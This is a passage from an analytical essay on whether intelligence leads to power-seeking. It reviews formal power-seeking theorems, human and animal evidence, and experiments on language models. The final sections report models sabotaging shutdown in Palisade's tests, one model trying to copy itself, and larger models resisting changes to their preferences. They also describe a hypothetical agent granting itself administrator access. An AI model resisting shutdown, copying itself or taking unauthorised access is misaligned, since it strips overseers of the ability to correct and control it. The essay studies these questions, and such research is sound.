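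Turner raised a similar problem in his later writing. Real reward functions depend on a few features, such as the number of dots that Pac-Man eats, and don't give every state a separate number. Shuffling the rewards among all the states therefore produces many goals that nobody would specify. Turner also found that the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears if the possible goals include every preference an agent could have about its own actions. An agent that is switched off might still "press" buttons that no longer do anything, and it would have as many possible sequences of presses as a running agent, so as many of these goals favour being shut down as staying on.

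### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues prove a result about shutdown, which even a selfless agent would have a reason to avoid, while the worry is about agents that permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Resistance to shutdown is still worth worrying about, because it would make other mistakes harder to correct. But a real agent might have to deceive or injure someone to get through a door, which the agent in the example never has to do, and the theorems don't cover how it would judge those actions.

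Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, and that we learn little about it by rearranging those goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he was lucky to avoid that. If we add the options of blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, a crime is best in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements, up from one of two, but he is hardly more likely to commit one. His upbringing and ability to learn right from wrong made some arrangements much more likely than others. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent agent with imperfect training could likewise learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

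This is a strong objection to using the theorems on an agent whose values we already have good reason to trust. It is weaker if training leaves an agent's preferences about shutdown largely open, since the agent might then easily have ended up with different ones. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad applies his doubts to the whole family of such theorems, including some about trained agents.

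### Imperfect agents

Turner and colleagues assume that the agent always makes the best possible choices and can observe everything relevant. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli dropped both assumptions. They found that agents still tend to seek power if their way of making decisions is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing an agent's goal can redirect it to different outcomes.

Suppose an agent in the hall looks at only two of the six permanent states, picked at random, and heads for the better one. Each state is still equally likely to be its destination, so it still chooses Off one time in six. The same is true of an agent that always heads for the *worst* state. In these cases, the tendency to avoid Off doesn't come from skill at choosing where to go.

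The agent does need enough skill to reach the state it has chosen. If it plans all the way to a permanent state with probability q, and otherwise picks one of the three doors at random, its chance of choosing Room B is

q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × 1/3.

An agent that never plans chooses Room B a third of the time, one that plans half the time chooses it 42% of the time, and one that always plans chooses it half the time. The chance of choosing Off falls from 1/3 for an agent that never plans to 1/6 for one that always does. Better planning therefore makes agents more likely to seek power in this example, even though their final goals are just as random as before. Once an agent plans reliably, more intelligence would not make it any more likely to choose Room B.

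### Agents that people train

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár studied trained agents. They assume that an agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received during training, then put it in a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutdown. If its goal could have differed in ways that affect this choice without changing its rewards in training, a version of the theorem applies, and the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

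For example, developers might train an agent with only Room A's two exits available and teach it to prefer the first. If its other preferences remain random, it will still choose Off one time in six when it first sees the whole hall, because its training didn't cover Off. If the developers also teach it to prefer Off to both of Room A's exits, it will choose Off half the time. That is a large improvement, but it will choose Room B, which it never encountered in training, the other half of the time.

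The weak point is the assumption that whatever training doesn't settle remains random. Turner now rejects that kind of reasoning for trained neural networks, and calls his own power-seeking papers irrelevant counting arguments. In his example, researchers trained a network on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, and there are far more ways to get the 992 right and most of the others wrong than to get them all right. Counting would therefore lead us to expect a network that can't add, but it learned to add new numbers correctly.

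Turner also thinks the first theorems encouraged a mistake about reward. They treat reward as what an agent wants, but in training it controls how strongly the computer adjusts the network after each action. He thinks better of his later work with Tadepalli, and still finds the theorems informative about agents that choose plans by their outcomes. He worries, among other things, about people deliberately turning AI models into agents and giving them large projects. That would be a reason to look at the particular goals people give their agents, which we can't learn from the theorems.

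The addition example shows that a trained network isn't necessarily likely to behave as most possible networks would. It doesn't show that trained systems will shut down when asked. Addition has a simple rule that fits all the training problems, and a network that learns the rule will get new problems right. A system whose training rarely involved shutdown may not have learned such a rule for shutdown.

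### Gallow's three biases

Gallow also draws an agent's goals at random, but finds much less support for Bostrom's list. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives every "world", a complete way that history could go, a number for how much she likes it. He assumes that the expected number is the same for every world, that she is as likely to like a world more than this average as less, and that knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes the others.

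On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, so a plan to build a power station has no advantage over a plan to dance the Macarena. But Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more than two options or can make a series of choices.

**Leaving less to chance.** Suppose Sia has three options. One leads to a particular world for certain, and the other two are coin tosses between separate pairs of worlds. The value of a coin toss is the average of how much she values its two worlds, so it tends to be middling. The certain option is more often extremely good or extremely bad for her, so it is more often the best of the three. If her desires follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, she picks the certain option about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32% of the time.

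Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. The possible results are keeping her desires and getting the first prize, keeping them and getting the second, or changing them and getting the first. If each is equally likely to be the one she now likes best, she keeps her desires two times out of three. Keeping one's desires is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's results support.

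Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave her more choices later, whether she sticks to a plan or decides afresh each day. For example, in one game she can take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes and she values them at random, the first is the best one time in five, so she waits on the first day four times out of five.

Gallow distinguishes the third bias, which sounds like a desire for power, from a desire to survive. He imagines that Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Suppose the game lasts at most five rounds. Sia then has six possible plans, since she can stop before any of the five rounds or play them all. Five of these plans begin with pulling the trigger, so if she were equally likely to choose any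 of the six, she would play the first round five times out of six.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, better technology or more resources. Better thinking might leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what she will choose once she is cleverer. He also doubts that the biases would lead her to eliminate people. The outcome of an attempt would depend on how people responded, which is hard to predict, and a world without people might give her fewer choices. He warns that one option can be more likely than another and still be very unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they hardly ever pick either.

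### Whole plans and first moves

Gallow published a draft of the argument in *Instrumental Convergence?* online and answered readers' objections. One reader pointed out that comparing complete plans two at a time doesn't tell us how most plans begin. In the hall, for example, a random agent is equally likely to prefer Off or any particular exit from Room B, as Gallow's result implies. But it takes the door to Room B three times as often as it chooses Off, because Room B has three exits.

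The reader imagined an agent that can either make a million small changes to the world or first improve its technology and then make much larger ones. Nearly all the best plans might begin with better technology, even though no single plan that begins this way has an advantage over a single plan that doesn't. Gallow replied that two of the biases he describes conflict here. If an early move opens up more choices, more plans will begin with it, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias would be stronger in the reader's example.

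Gallow has shown that we can't conclude that agents seek technology or resources just because their desires are random, and that whether they do depends on the situation. His result doesn't rule out that such agents seek them.

### Tarsney's four rankings

Tarsney tries to identify when we can be sure of the answer. He describes each situation by the "lotteries" it makes available, where a lottery gives each possible final outcome a probability. An agent with more power can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He assumes that his random agents maximise expected utility, that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no goals are ruled out, and that no agent is indifferent to everything.

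He then ranks situations by power in four ways, and proves how a random agent would choose between a stronger and a weaker one.

| Ranking | What the stronger situation offers | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the weaker situation, and more | Over 50% |
| Interiority | Every lottery in the weaker situation, with room to improve on it in any direction | 100% |
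| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the weaker situation's lotteries, and more | At least 50% |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy, with room to improve in any direction | Over 50% |

Locking one of Room B's three exits gives an example of inclusion, because the unlocked room offers everything the locked one does. A random agent wants the locked exit a third of the time, and otherwise doesn't care which version of the room it gets. If it tosses a coin whenever it doesn't care, it picks the unlocked room two thirds of the time.

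Interiority is a more demanding condition. Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent with an old computer can give any one of them a 50% chance, leaving 25% for each of the others. A better computer raises the 50% to 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. Every agent that prefers some outcome to another wants the better computer and would take some risk to get it. For example, an agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 would accept up to a 37.5% chance of ending up with nothing, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

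Room B is stronger than Room A only by permuted inclusion, because their exits lead to different places. Tarsney shows that extra lotteries of this kind don't always attract more agents. In his example, one path leads to a lottery in which the first outcome is more likely than the second. The other path is stronger by this ranking because it offers a choice of two lotteries, both of which make the second outcome more likely than the first. Agents that prefer the first outcome still take the first path. The extra lottery benefits only agents that prefer the second outcome, which would have taken the other path anyway, so the split is 50–50.

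Tarsney's results give some support to the idea that random agents seek survival. He assumes that a dead agent gets a single lottery, and that a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. Survival is then stronger by inclusion, because the living agent's options include the dead agent's. Similarly, free information never removes an option, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

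This explains much of the apparent conflict with Gallow. In Gallow's model, being dead and being alive but idle are different worlds, and Sia might value them very differently, so she can't get what death offers by staying alive and doing nothing. Gallow's approach allows for stranger desires, which suits an argument from complete ignorance. Tarsney's seems closer to how most practical goals work. An agent that wants paperclips doesn't care whether it is dead or idle if the number of paperclips is the same.

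### Why no ranking covers everything

Real choices usually involve trade-offs, so the four rankings may all fail to apply. For example, a purchasing agent might have to choose between a larger budget and access to more suppliers. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could always predict which of two situations a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof compares the power to prevent with the power to promote. With six possible outcomes, the power to prevent lets the agent rule out any one and leaves the other five equally likely. The power to promote lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/8 and leaves the other five at 1/8 each.

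| | Prevent | Promote |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome worth 0, the rest worth 1 | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, the rest worth 0 | 0.20 | 0.375 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Ranking "promote" above "prevent" will therefore be wrong about a population in which nearly every agent is easy to please, and the opposite ranking will be wrong about one in which nearly every agent is hard to please. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we can't tell which population it came from, so any ranking that predicts choices correctly has to leave some pairs unranked.

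Near-absolute power is an exception. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome for certain, so no other situation is worth more to it, whatever it wants and however easy or hard it is to please. Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but Tarsney points out that being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as attractive.

An agent might still decide not to seek near-absolute power. Suppose its present options are worth 0.67, near-absolute power would be worth 0.99, and a failed attempt would be worth nothing. It will try only if its chance of success is above 68%. An agent that is already content, with options worth 0.95, needs a 96% chance. Tarsney thinks we can predict little from the usefulness of power about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking it is risky. He thinks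 we can predict more about an agent so capable that it has a good chance of taking control of nearly everything.

### When training selects the goals

None of these researchers claims that developers pick goals at random. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Gallow accepts Bostrom's assumption of random desires for the sake of argument, but considers it a fair objection that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. One reader of his draft said that the only non-arbitrary distribution of goals is the one that training actually produces.

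Training could make power-seeking much rarer than it is among agents with random goals. If 95% of training runs produced an agent that always chose Off when asked, and only the failures had random goals, about 4% of agents would avoid Off (0.05 × 5/6), compared with 83% if all of them had random goals. An agent could also learn to dislike the act of seizing power, whatever it might gain. Tarsney accepts that no one could then be certain such an agent would choose even the better computer, but adds that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to such acts as averse to them.

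Training could also make power-seeking more common if it reinforces getting extra access, as it did for the office agent. The failures would then tend toward power-seeking, and all 5% might avoid Off. Developers could also select for agents that are hard to satisfy if customers want a system that keeps looking for a better result.

Tarsney says that even a 50–50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but such a figure comes from assuming random goals, and he doesn't argue that real agents' goals will be close to random. An estimate for real agents would have to start from how they were trained and what they do when they could gain power.

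## Whether cleverer people and animals want more power

Psychologists have spent decades comparing people's test scores with their ambitions and careers, and biologists have watched many species compete for rank. Among people, cognitive ability is weakly linked to wanting power and more strongly linked to getting it.

### Wanting power

*Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) contains the largest collection of evidence on whether cleverer people want more power. It pools studies that measured both personality and general mental ability, meaning overall performance on cognitive tests. In 159 samples with 418,630 people, ability had an average correlation of 0.09 with dominance. Correcting for random errors in tests and questionnaires, which make correlations look weaker than they are, raises the average to 0.11.

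About 85% of those people came from one study, Project Talent, which tested American high-school students in 1960. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, Stanek and Ones (2023) repeated the calculation without it. With 64,083 people, they got nearly the same result, 0.08 before the correction and 0.10 after. But results varied more among the remaining studies. Stanek and Ones estimate that the true correlation is between −0.03 and 0.24 in 80% of settings, so there may be no connection in some groups.

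Squaring the correlation of 0.11 between cognitive ability and dominance gives 0.012, so differences in cognitive ability account for about 1% of the differences in dominance. If both traits follow a bell curve, 53.5% of people with above-average ability are also above average in dominance, compared with 46.5% of everyone else. LeCun's claim that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate is slightly wrong about people, but a good approximation.

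A small correlation can matter more at the extremes. On the same assumption, someone with an IQ of 145 has a 2.2% chance of being among the most dominant 1% of people, about twice the usual chance. *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones's book about their findings, quotes a guideline that correlations of around 0.10 are small but may have important effects in the long run.

Dominance is only one of the traits they studied. The table gives the corrected correlations with general mental ability for several others.

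| Trait | Correlation | Samples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 0.11 | 159 | 418,630 |
| Ambition | 0.06 | 78 | 46,473 |
| Narcissism | 0.03 | 15 | 8,609 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.01 | 17 | 3,247 |
| Need for cognition (enjoying hard thinking) | 0.28 | 29 | 9,476 |
| Interest in ideas | 0.40 | 83 | 27,990 |

Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate other people for one's own ends, has almost no correlation with general ability. Stanek and Ones report a correlation of 0.20 with fluid ability, which is skill at solving unfamiliar problems, though from only three samples with 1,070 people. Dominance, however, correlates less with fluid ability (0.06) than with general ability. Fluid ability is probably the closest of these measures to intelligence in Bostrom's sense, so it is hard to say whether better planners want more power or are just a little more willing to manipulate people.

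None of these scales exactly measures a desire for power. A dominance questionnaire typically asks people whether they take charge, and a clever woman might truthfully say yes because her colleagues keep asking her to. She might also be more confident, as general ability correlates 0.25 with self-esteem. *Of Anchors & Sails* reports that dominance has some of its highest correlations, 0.14 to 0.16, with how quickly people come up with words and ideas. Some of the connection between intelligence and dominance may therefore come from people who talk easily.

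Psychologists have more direct measures of the desire for power. They often measure the "power motive" by asking people to write stories about pictures, then counting the references to influence and status. They measure "motivation to lead" by asking people how much they want to be leaders and why. The two can differ because someone may agree to lead out of duty, like the council candidate whose party asked her to run. Psychologists can't use dominance scores to tell her apart from the candidate who likes being in charge.

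The scales also focus on power over other people. A physicist who wants a bigger laboratory is seeking power-to, and may have a low dominance score. The last two rows of the table show that cleverer people tend to seek out chances to think. This is at best weak support for Bostrom, who lists better thinking among the things that help with almost any goal, because cleverer people seem to enjoy thinking for its own sake. People who enjoy thinking may also score higher on intelligence tests because they have practised more.

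A narrow range of ability in a sample can make a correlation look weaker than it is. Rammstedt, Lechner and Danner (2018), in *Relationships between Personality and Cognitive Ability*, note that critics have often faulted research in this area for using small, selective samples, many made up of college students. If the correlation between ability and dominance is 0.11 in the whole population, it will be only about 0.07 among the more able half. Stanek and Ones didn't correct for this, so their figure may be a little low. But only a very large correction would turn 0.11 into a strong relationship, and Project Talent's students were not a selective sample.

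### Getting power

Judge, Colbert and Ilies combined 151 samples in *Intelligence and leadership* (2004) and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for narrow ranges of ability. They considered this much weaker than earlier researchers had believed. The uncorrected 0.21 is the fairer figure to compare with the 0.11 for dominance. On these figures, intelligence accounts for about 4% of the differences in leadership and about 1% of the differences in dominance.

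Leadership correlated more strongly with how intelligent people seemed to others than with their scores on written tests. *A meta-analytic review of the associations of personality, intelligence, and physical size* (Grosz, van Aert and Back, 2024), which draws on 276 samples, also links appearances to status in face-to-face groups. Its results fit only partly with the idea that people gain status through dominance. They fit better with the idea that people gain it by seeming competent and good, which assertive and outgoing people find easier. However, status here includes being liked and respected, which doesn't necessarily give someone power over others.

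The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suspects that intelligence and power are only very weakly connected at the top. Someone pointed out to him that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many domains, then Donald Trump is the most intelligent person alive. Patel concludes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that this definition makes intelligence the same as power, and that by its standard nobody was ever more intelligent than Stalin. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, he thinks its correlation with extreme power might be even weaker than that of height, and he notes that physicists are not running the world.

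The physicists are poor evidence because there are so few of them. If one adult in 1,000 were a physicist, and physicists were ten times as likely as other people to hold great power, about 99% of powerful people would still not be physicists.

Intelligence can help people gain power even if the most powerful people aren't the cleverest. If power followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.27 with cognitive ability, people who only just made it into the most powerful one in 10,000 would have an average IQ of about 115. This is well above the population average of 100, but millions of people with little power would score higher.

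### Height against intelligence

The Swedish army collected data that can test Patel's comparison. Military service was compulsory, so nearly every Swedish man spent two days taking tests at about 18. The army measured his height and cognitive ability, and a psychologist interviewed him. The psychologist gave higher ratings to men who were outgoing, persistent, emotionally stable and willing to take responsibility. Economists call this rating "noncognitive ability".

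Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched these records with the later careers of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point from 2004 to 2010. The table's second column shows where the typical head of a large company (one with assets of more than 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion) ranked among all the men tested. The third shows how much each trait counted towards becoming chief executive of any company.

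| Trait at 18 | Median large-company chief executive scored above | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Noncognitive ability | 92% of men | 58% |
| Cognitive ability | 83% of men | 31% |
| Height | 74% of men | 12% |

Cognitive ability counted for more than twice as much as height, so Patel's guess is wrong for chief executives. Height still mattered a surprising amount. The researchers calculated that a man 10 cm shorter than a rival needed about 9 more IQ points to have the same chance.

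Tall men are more likely to be managers partly because they have higher ability on average. *Are tall men more likely to be leaders because of height bias* (2010) summarises another Swedish study, in which an extra 10 cm of height was associated with a 2.2-percentage-point higher chance of being a manager. Differences in cognitive and noncognitive ability explained at least half of this association.

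In other respects the Swedish data support Patel. His main point is that power comes from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. The interview was the best measure of such skills, and also the best predictor of who became a chief executive. The median large-company chief executive was at the 83rd percentile for intelligence, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114, and fewer than one in five were in the top 5%. For every large-company chief executive, Adams and colleagues found more than 100 managers who had a better combination of the three traits than the median one but never ran a large company during those years.

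Perhaps the cleverest people don't want to run large companies. Knüpfer and his colleagues consider this possibility in a Science Norway article, which suggests that many such people may think the pressure and uncertainty aren't worth the money. That would be a clear case of intelligent agents finding power useful but not worth its drawbacks. It can't be the whole explanation, because a third of the men with a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive had gone into management. Most of these managers presumably wanted promotion, and about 3,600 of them were already running smaller companies.

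Family connections can also take the place of ability in gaining power. Chief executives of family firms who were founders or heirs scored about half a standard deviation (7 to 8 IQ points) lower in cognitive ability than chief executives of companies with no controlling family. An heir may have gained power without wanting it more than anyone else did.

Patel was writing about extreme power, and a ruler of the Soviet Union had far more power than the head of a Swedish company. There have been too few rulers like Stalin to calculate a useful correlation, and none of them took a standard test at 18. A dictator's rise may also depend much more on ruthlessness and luck than a chief executive's does.

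### Running for office and winning

Politics makes it easier to separate wanting power from getting it, because candidates have to put themselves forward before anyone can choose them. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 200,000 people who ran for local or national office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won a seat at least once. For men born from 1951 to 1980, the researchers also had the army's test results.

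Mayors had scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man in cognitive ability, and members of parliament had scored 0.84 above. If scores follow a bell curve, the average mayor did better than about 75% of men and the average member of parliament better than about 80%. Lawyers, doctors and academic social scientists scored higher than mayors. Mayors had the same average scores as the heads of companies with 25 to 250 employees, although the mayors earned much less.

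The politicians who won were considerably more able than those who ran and lost. The clearest measure covers both women and men, and compares a person's income with that of people of similar age, education and employment in the same area. Unsuccessful candidates for local councils scored 0.19 standard deviations above average, successful ones 0.58, mayors 1 and members of parliament 1.4.

So the people who tried to get power were not very different from everybody else, and most of the difference appeared when parties and voters chose among them. But running is an imperfect sign of wanting power. Swedish parties put up long lists of candidates, and someone near the bottom may just be helping out. Others may want power but not run because they expect to lose.

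Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their siblings to check whether able people win elections only because they come from privileged families. The gap in cognitive ability between elected politicians and their siblings was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population, so family background can explain only a minority of the difference. The fathers of elected councillors had earned about as much as other men their age, whereas the fathers of chief executives had often been rich. Family wealth is therefore a more serious problem for the studies of business than for this one.

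More power did not always go with more ability. Dal Bó and colleagues say that Swedes commonly see mayors as more influential than ordinary members of parliament, because municipalities run schools and elderly care. But the mayors had lower cognitive scores than the members of parliament. The research also provides little evidence about the politicians' motives. Earlier interviews and surveys in Sweden suggest that many people enter politics because they care about policy or enjoy the company, and few of them may want power for its own sake.

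All this evidence comes from one rich and very stable democracy, where parties had good reasons to promote competent people. In a country where a ruler promotes only loyal supporters, ability might even be a disadvantage.

### Rank among animals

LeCun and Zador argued that an animal can be intelligent without wanting rank, and gave elephants and orangutans as examples. Elephants are certainly intelligent. Scientific American's *The Science Is In* describes how they remember water holes hundreds of kilometres apart, make fly switches out of twigs, and plug drinking holes with balls of chewed bark.

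Male elephants provide even better evidence than the comparison between the sexes. *Do Elephants Have Souls?*, in The New Atlantis, describes a state called musth, which a bull enters periodically from early adulthood. His testosterone surges, and he becomes extremely aggressive and defers only to a bigger bull. His intelligence presumably stays the same, but he wants to dominate others much more during musth than at other times. Size, rather than cunning, largely determines which bull gets his way.

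The desire for rank is also common in less intelligent animals. In most primate species, some individuals are more dominant than others, and LeCun points out that baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate much like chimpanzees do. Intelligence may instead affect how animals pursue rank. Male chimpanzees form alliances to bring down a leader whom none of them could beat alone. A young spotted hyena can do well without such scheming because it usually takes the rank just below its mother's.

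An animal's rank can affect how it performs in a test, which makes it harder to compare the intelligence of high-ranking and low-ranking animals. In 1999 the primatologists Christine Drea and Kim Wallen taught a colony of rhesus monkeys to find food by colour. Monkeys from low-ranking families did badly when the whole colony was present but well when the higher-ranking monkeys were elsewhere, so they had learned the task but were holding back in front of the others. A researcher who tested only the whole colony would have wrongly concluded that the dominant monkeys were much cleverer.

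Intelligence and power may still be historically connected in primates. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed in 1976 that primates became intelligent mainly to deal with each other. A rival, unlike a fruit tree, can change its behaviour once a monkey has worked it out. A monkey that can remember who is allied with whom, or mislead a competitor, will win more food and mates and leave more offspring. Its descendants then face cleverer rivals, so they benefit from being even more intelligent. Biologists often call this the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis.

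On this hypothesis, primates that were already competing for rank became clever because it helped them win. We would see intelligence and ambition together in many primates even if becoming more intelligent never made any animal more ambitious.

Orangutans don't fit the hypothesis well, because they are clever but live mostly alone. Their ancestors may have been more sociable, or finding scattered fruit in a large forest may have required more intelligence than Humphrey thought. Judging by elephants, intelligence may also be useful in a complicated society whose members mostly cooperate.

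It is hard to decide between these explanations by counting species. If chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and humans all have large brains and some concern for rank, they may have inherited both from one ancestor, which would make them closer to one piece of evidence than four. Elephants are more informative because their ancestors separated from ours long before apes existed.

### What carries over to machines

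Evolution gave people broadly similar desires, so a correlation of 0.11 among them is weak evidence about machines, whose desires could differ much more. People may also differ too little in ability for the correlation to be informative. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* describes the argument that everyone from the village idiot to the supergenius occupies a very narrow band of possible intelligence. No human is capable enough to take over a country without help, so research on people can't include the kind of agent that most worries Carlsmith and Tarsney. This is true even if, as critics of the argument commonly reply, no single scale can rank every person, animal and machine.

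Patel argues that developers are making AI systems better at tasks like coding, which have little to do with how people get power. He doesn't deny that an AI could seek power, or have whatever skills and drives Trump has. His readers replied that extreme power can require intelligence even if it doesn't go to the most intelligent person. One asked whether Trump would achieve more with 10 extra IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

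In a longer reply on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay, a commenter points out that a great physicist may be hopeless with people, while Trump knows little about what physics could do for him. An AI trained on the right data could understand both people and physics. It could also run as thousands of nearly identical copies working towards the same goals, whereas a human leader has to win over followers who have their own goals.

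Patel's own argument strengthens this reply. He thinks intelligence matters much more for groups than for individuals, because cleverer societies cooperate better. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain built an empire with the help of many people like him. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary markets, without any one AI having to outwit humanity. That could lead to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

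The Swedish evidence suggests how that could begin. Parties and companies gave power to abler people, who seem to have wanted it only slightly more than others did. Organisations that choose AI systems for their competence may likewise give the most power to the most capable systems, whatever those systems want.

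## Whether more capable AI systems seek more power

Researchers can run experiments on AI systems that they can't run on people. They can give a weak model and a strong one the same task, repeat it hundreds of times, and change a single sentence of the instructions. Since 2022, researchers have often observed power-seeking in such experiments, but it has not risen steadily with capability. In most cases, the behaviour seems to have served the task the model was working on.

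Suppose a model sorting a company's files gives itself administrator access without asking. It may be seeking power for its own sake, or it may need the access to finish the task. It may also be imitating familiar stories about ambitious machines, or have misunderstood what it was allowed to do. We can't tell which from a single run, but we sometimes can by changing part of the setup and running the model again.

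| Why the model took the access | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| The access helps with its task | Making the access useless for the task |
| It is imitating a story | Removing the dramatic details |
| It misread its instructions | Saying plainly what it may not do |
| It wants power for its own sake | Perhaps none of these |

A plain prohibition can also restrain a model that does want power, so it tells us most when the model ignores it.

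### What models say they want

Most early studies examined language models' answers to questions or agents' behaviour in games. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) used language models to write large sets of questions, then tested models of different sizes on them. Larger models' answers more often expressed a wish to acquire resources and keep their present goals, and further training on human ratings led to answers that expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. But larger models also agreed more with the user's stated opinion, so they may just have been better at guessing which answer was expected. In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games with labels for harmful and power-seeking choices. Agents trained to maximise their score often sought power, but the games' writers had decided which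 choices earned points, so this mainly shows that agents learn to seek power when doing so raises their score.

A model's stated desire for power is hard to score. *Cortex* (2026), a paper about memory in language models, uses a typical recent method, in which a second model scores each answer from 1 to 4. *Cortex* tells the second model to look for a desire to become more powerful, or for an answer that "acknowledges the value of having the power to influence people". A model could therefore raise its score by agreeing with Bostrom that power is useful, even if it doesn't want power.

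Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied models' preferences about power indirectly. They showed 23 models pairs of possible events, drawn from a list of 500, and asked each model which event it would prefer. The events included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers estimated a utility function for each model from thousands of these choices. They measured capability by the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of school and university subjects.

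More capable models had more consistent preferences. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's agent driving between three cities, in a quarter of all sets of three events. The largest models had them in less than 1%. Their ratings of gambles were also closer to the average rating of the possible results, so it is somewhat more reasonable to describe them as the expected-utility maximisers that Tarsney assumes.

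Mazeika and colleagues then scored the events by how much coercive power, which relies on physical force, and how much non-coercive power each would give an AI, and correlated both scores with each model's utilities. For non-coercive power, the correlation was moderately positive in most models and showed no trend with capability. For coercive power, it tended to be more negative in more capable models, though it was strongly positive in a few of them.

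This is the most direct evidence on whether more capable models *prefer* having power, and it gives little support to the idea that the preference grows with capability. The preference may even shrink slightly. Weaker models answer more erratically, and random errors make correlations look smaller. If all the models liked non-coercive power equally, the correlation should therefore rise with capability, and it didn't. For the same reason, some of the growing dislike of coercive power may be an existing dislike that is easier to measure in more capable models.

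Developers also train assistants to disapprove of force, and a more capable model may learn this better. In the study, models choose between two described events and have no particular task that power could help them complete. The study therefore mainly tests whether models value power for its own sake, rather than as a means to a goal.

Another of its experiments is closer to the example of the man with the bridge. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios in which one of two situations was more likely to lead to a good result, then checked whether models rated the situations accordingly. Larger models did so more consistently, which supports Bostrom's view that intelligence helps an agent recognise what is useful. The pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the models may have relied on what they already knew about the world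 rather than on the probabilities they were given.

Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their preferences, especially to strong ones. This resembles keeping one's present goals, the second item on Bostrom's list. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show models actively resisting such changes. Erratic answers could again explain part of the trend, since a model without settled preferences can't consistently reject changes to them.

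### Shutdown tests and invented offices

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether the kind of training matters. It compares models trained largely by reinforcement learning on tasks, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on human ratings of their answers. The researchers gave the models goals and looked for intermediate aims that nobody had requested. In one case, a model given the goal of making money tried to copy itself. The researchers expected more such aims from the task-trained models, for much the same reason that the office agent might come to want permissions. But models like o1 also reason for longer and solve harder problems, so a difference between the groups could come from capability, training or both.

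Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. It gave models easy maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. In an early round, it also told them to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's codex-mini still interfered in 12 runs out of 100, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, while models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied. Codex-mini is a version of o4-mini with extra training for programming, so the difference between those two models probably has more to do with that training than with intelligence.

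In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade found that how often models interfered with shutdown depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. Some models interfered in up to 97% of runs under some versions. The rate varied with how clearly the instructions told the model to allow shutdown and whether they mentioned its survival. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, argued that the models faced conflicting orders to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. When they told models that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance they had been studying disappeared.

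That counts strongly against a desire to survive in those versions of the test, because a model that feared shutdown would have had as much to fear after the clarification. Misread instructions don't explain every result, since Schlatter and colleagues still saw interference under quite explicit orders. But a model with a strong habit of finishing its work could behave this way without caring what happens to it afterwards.

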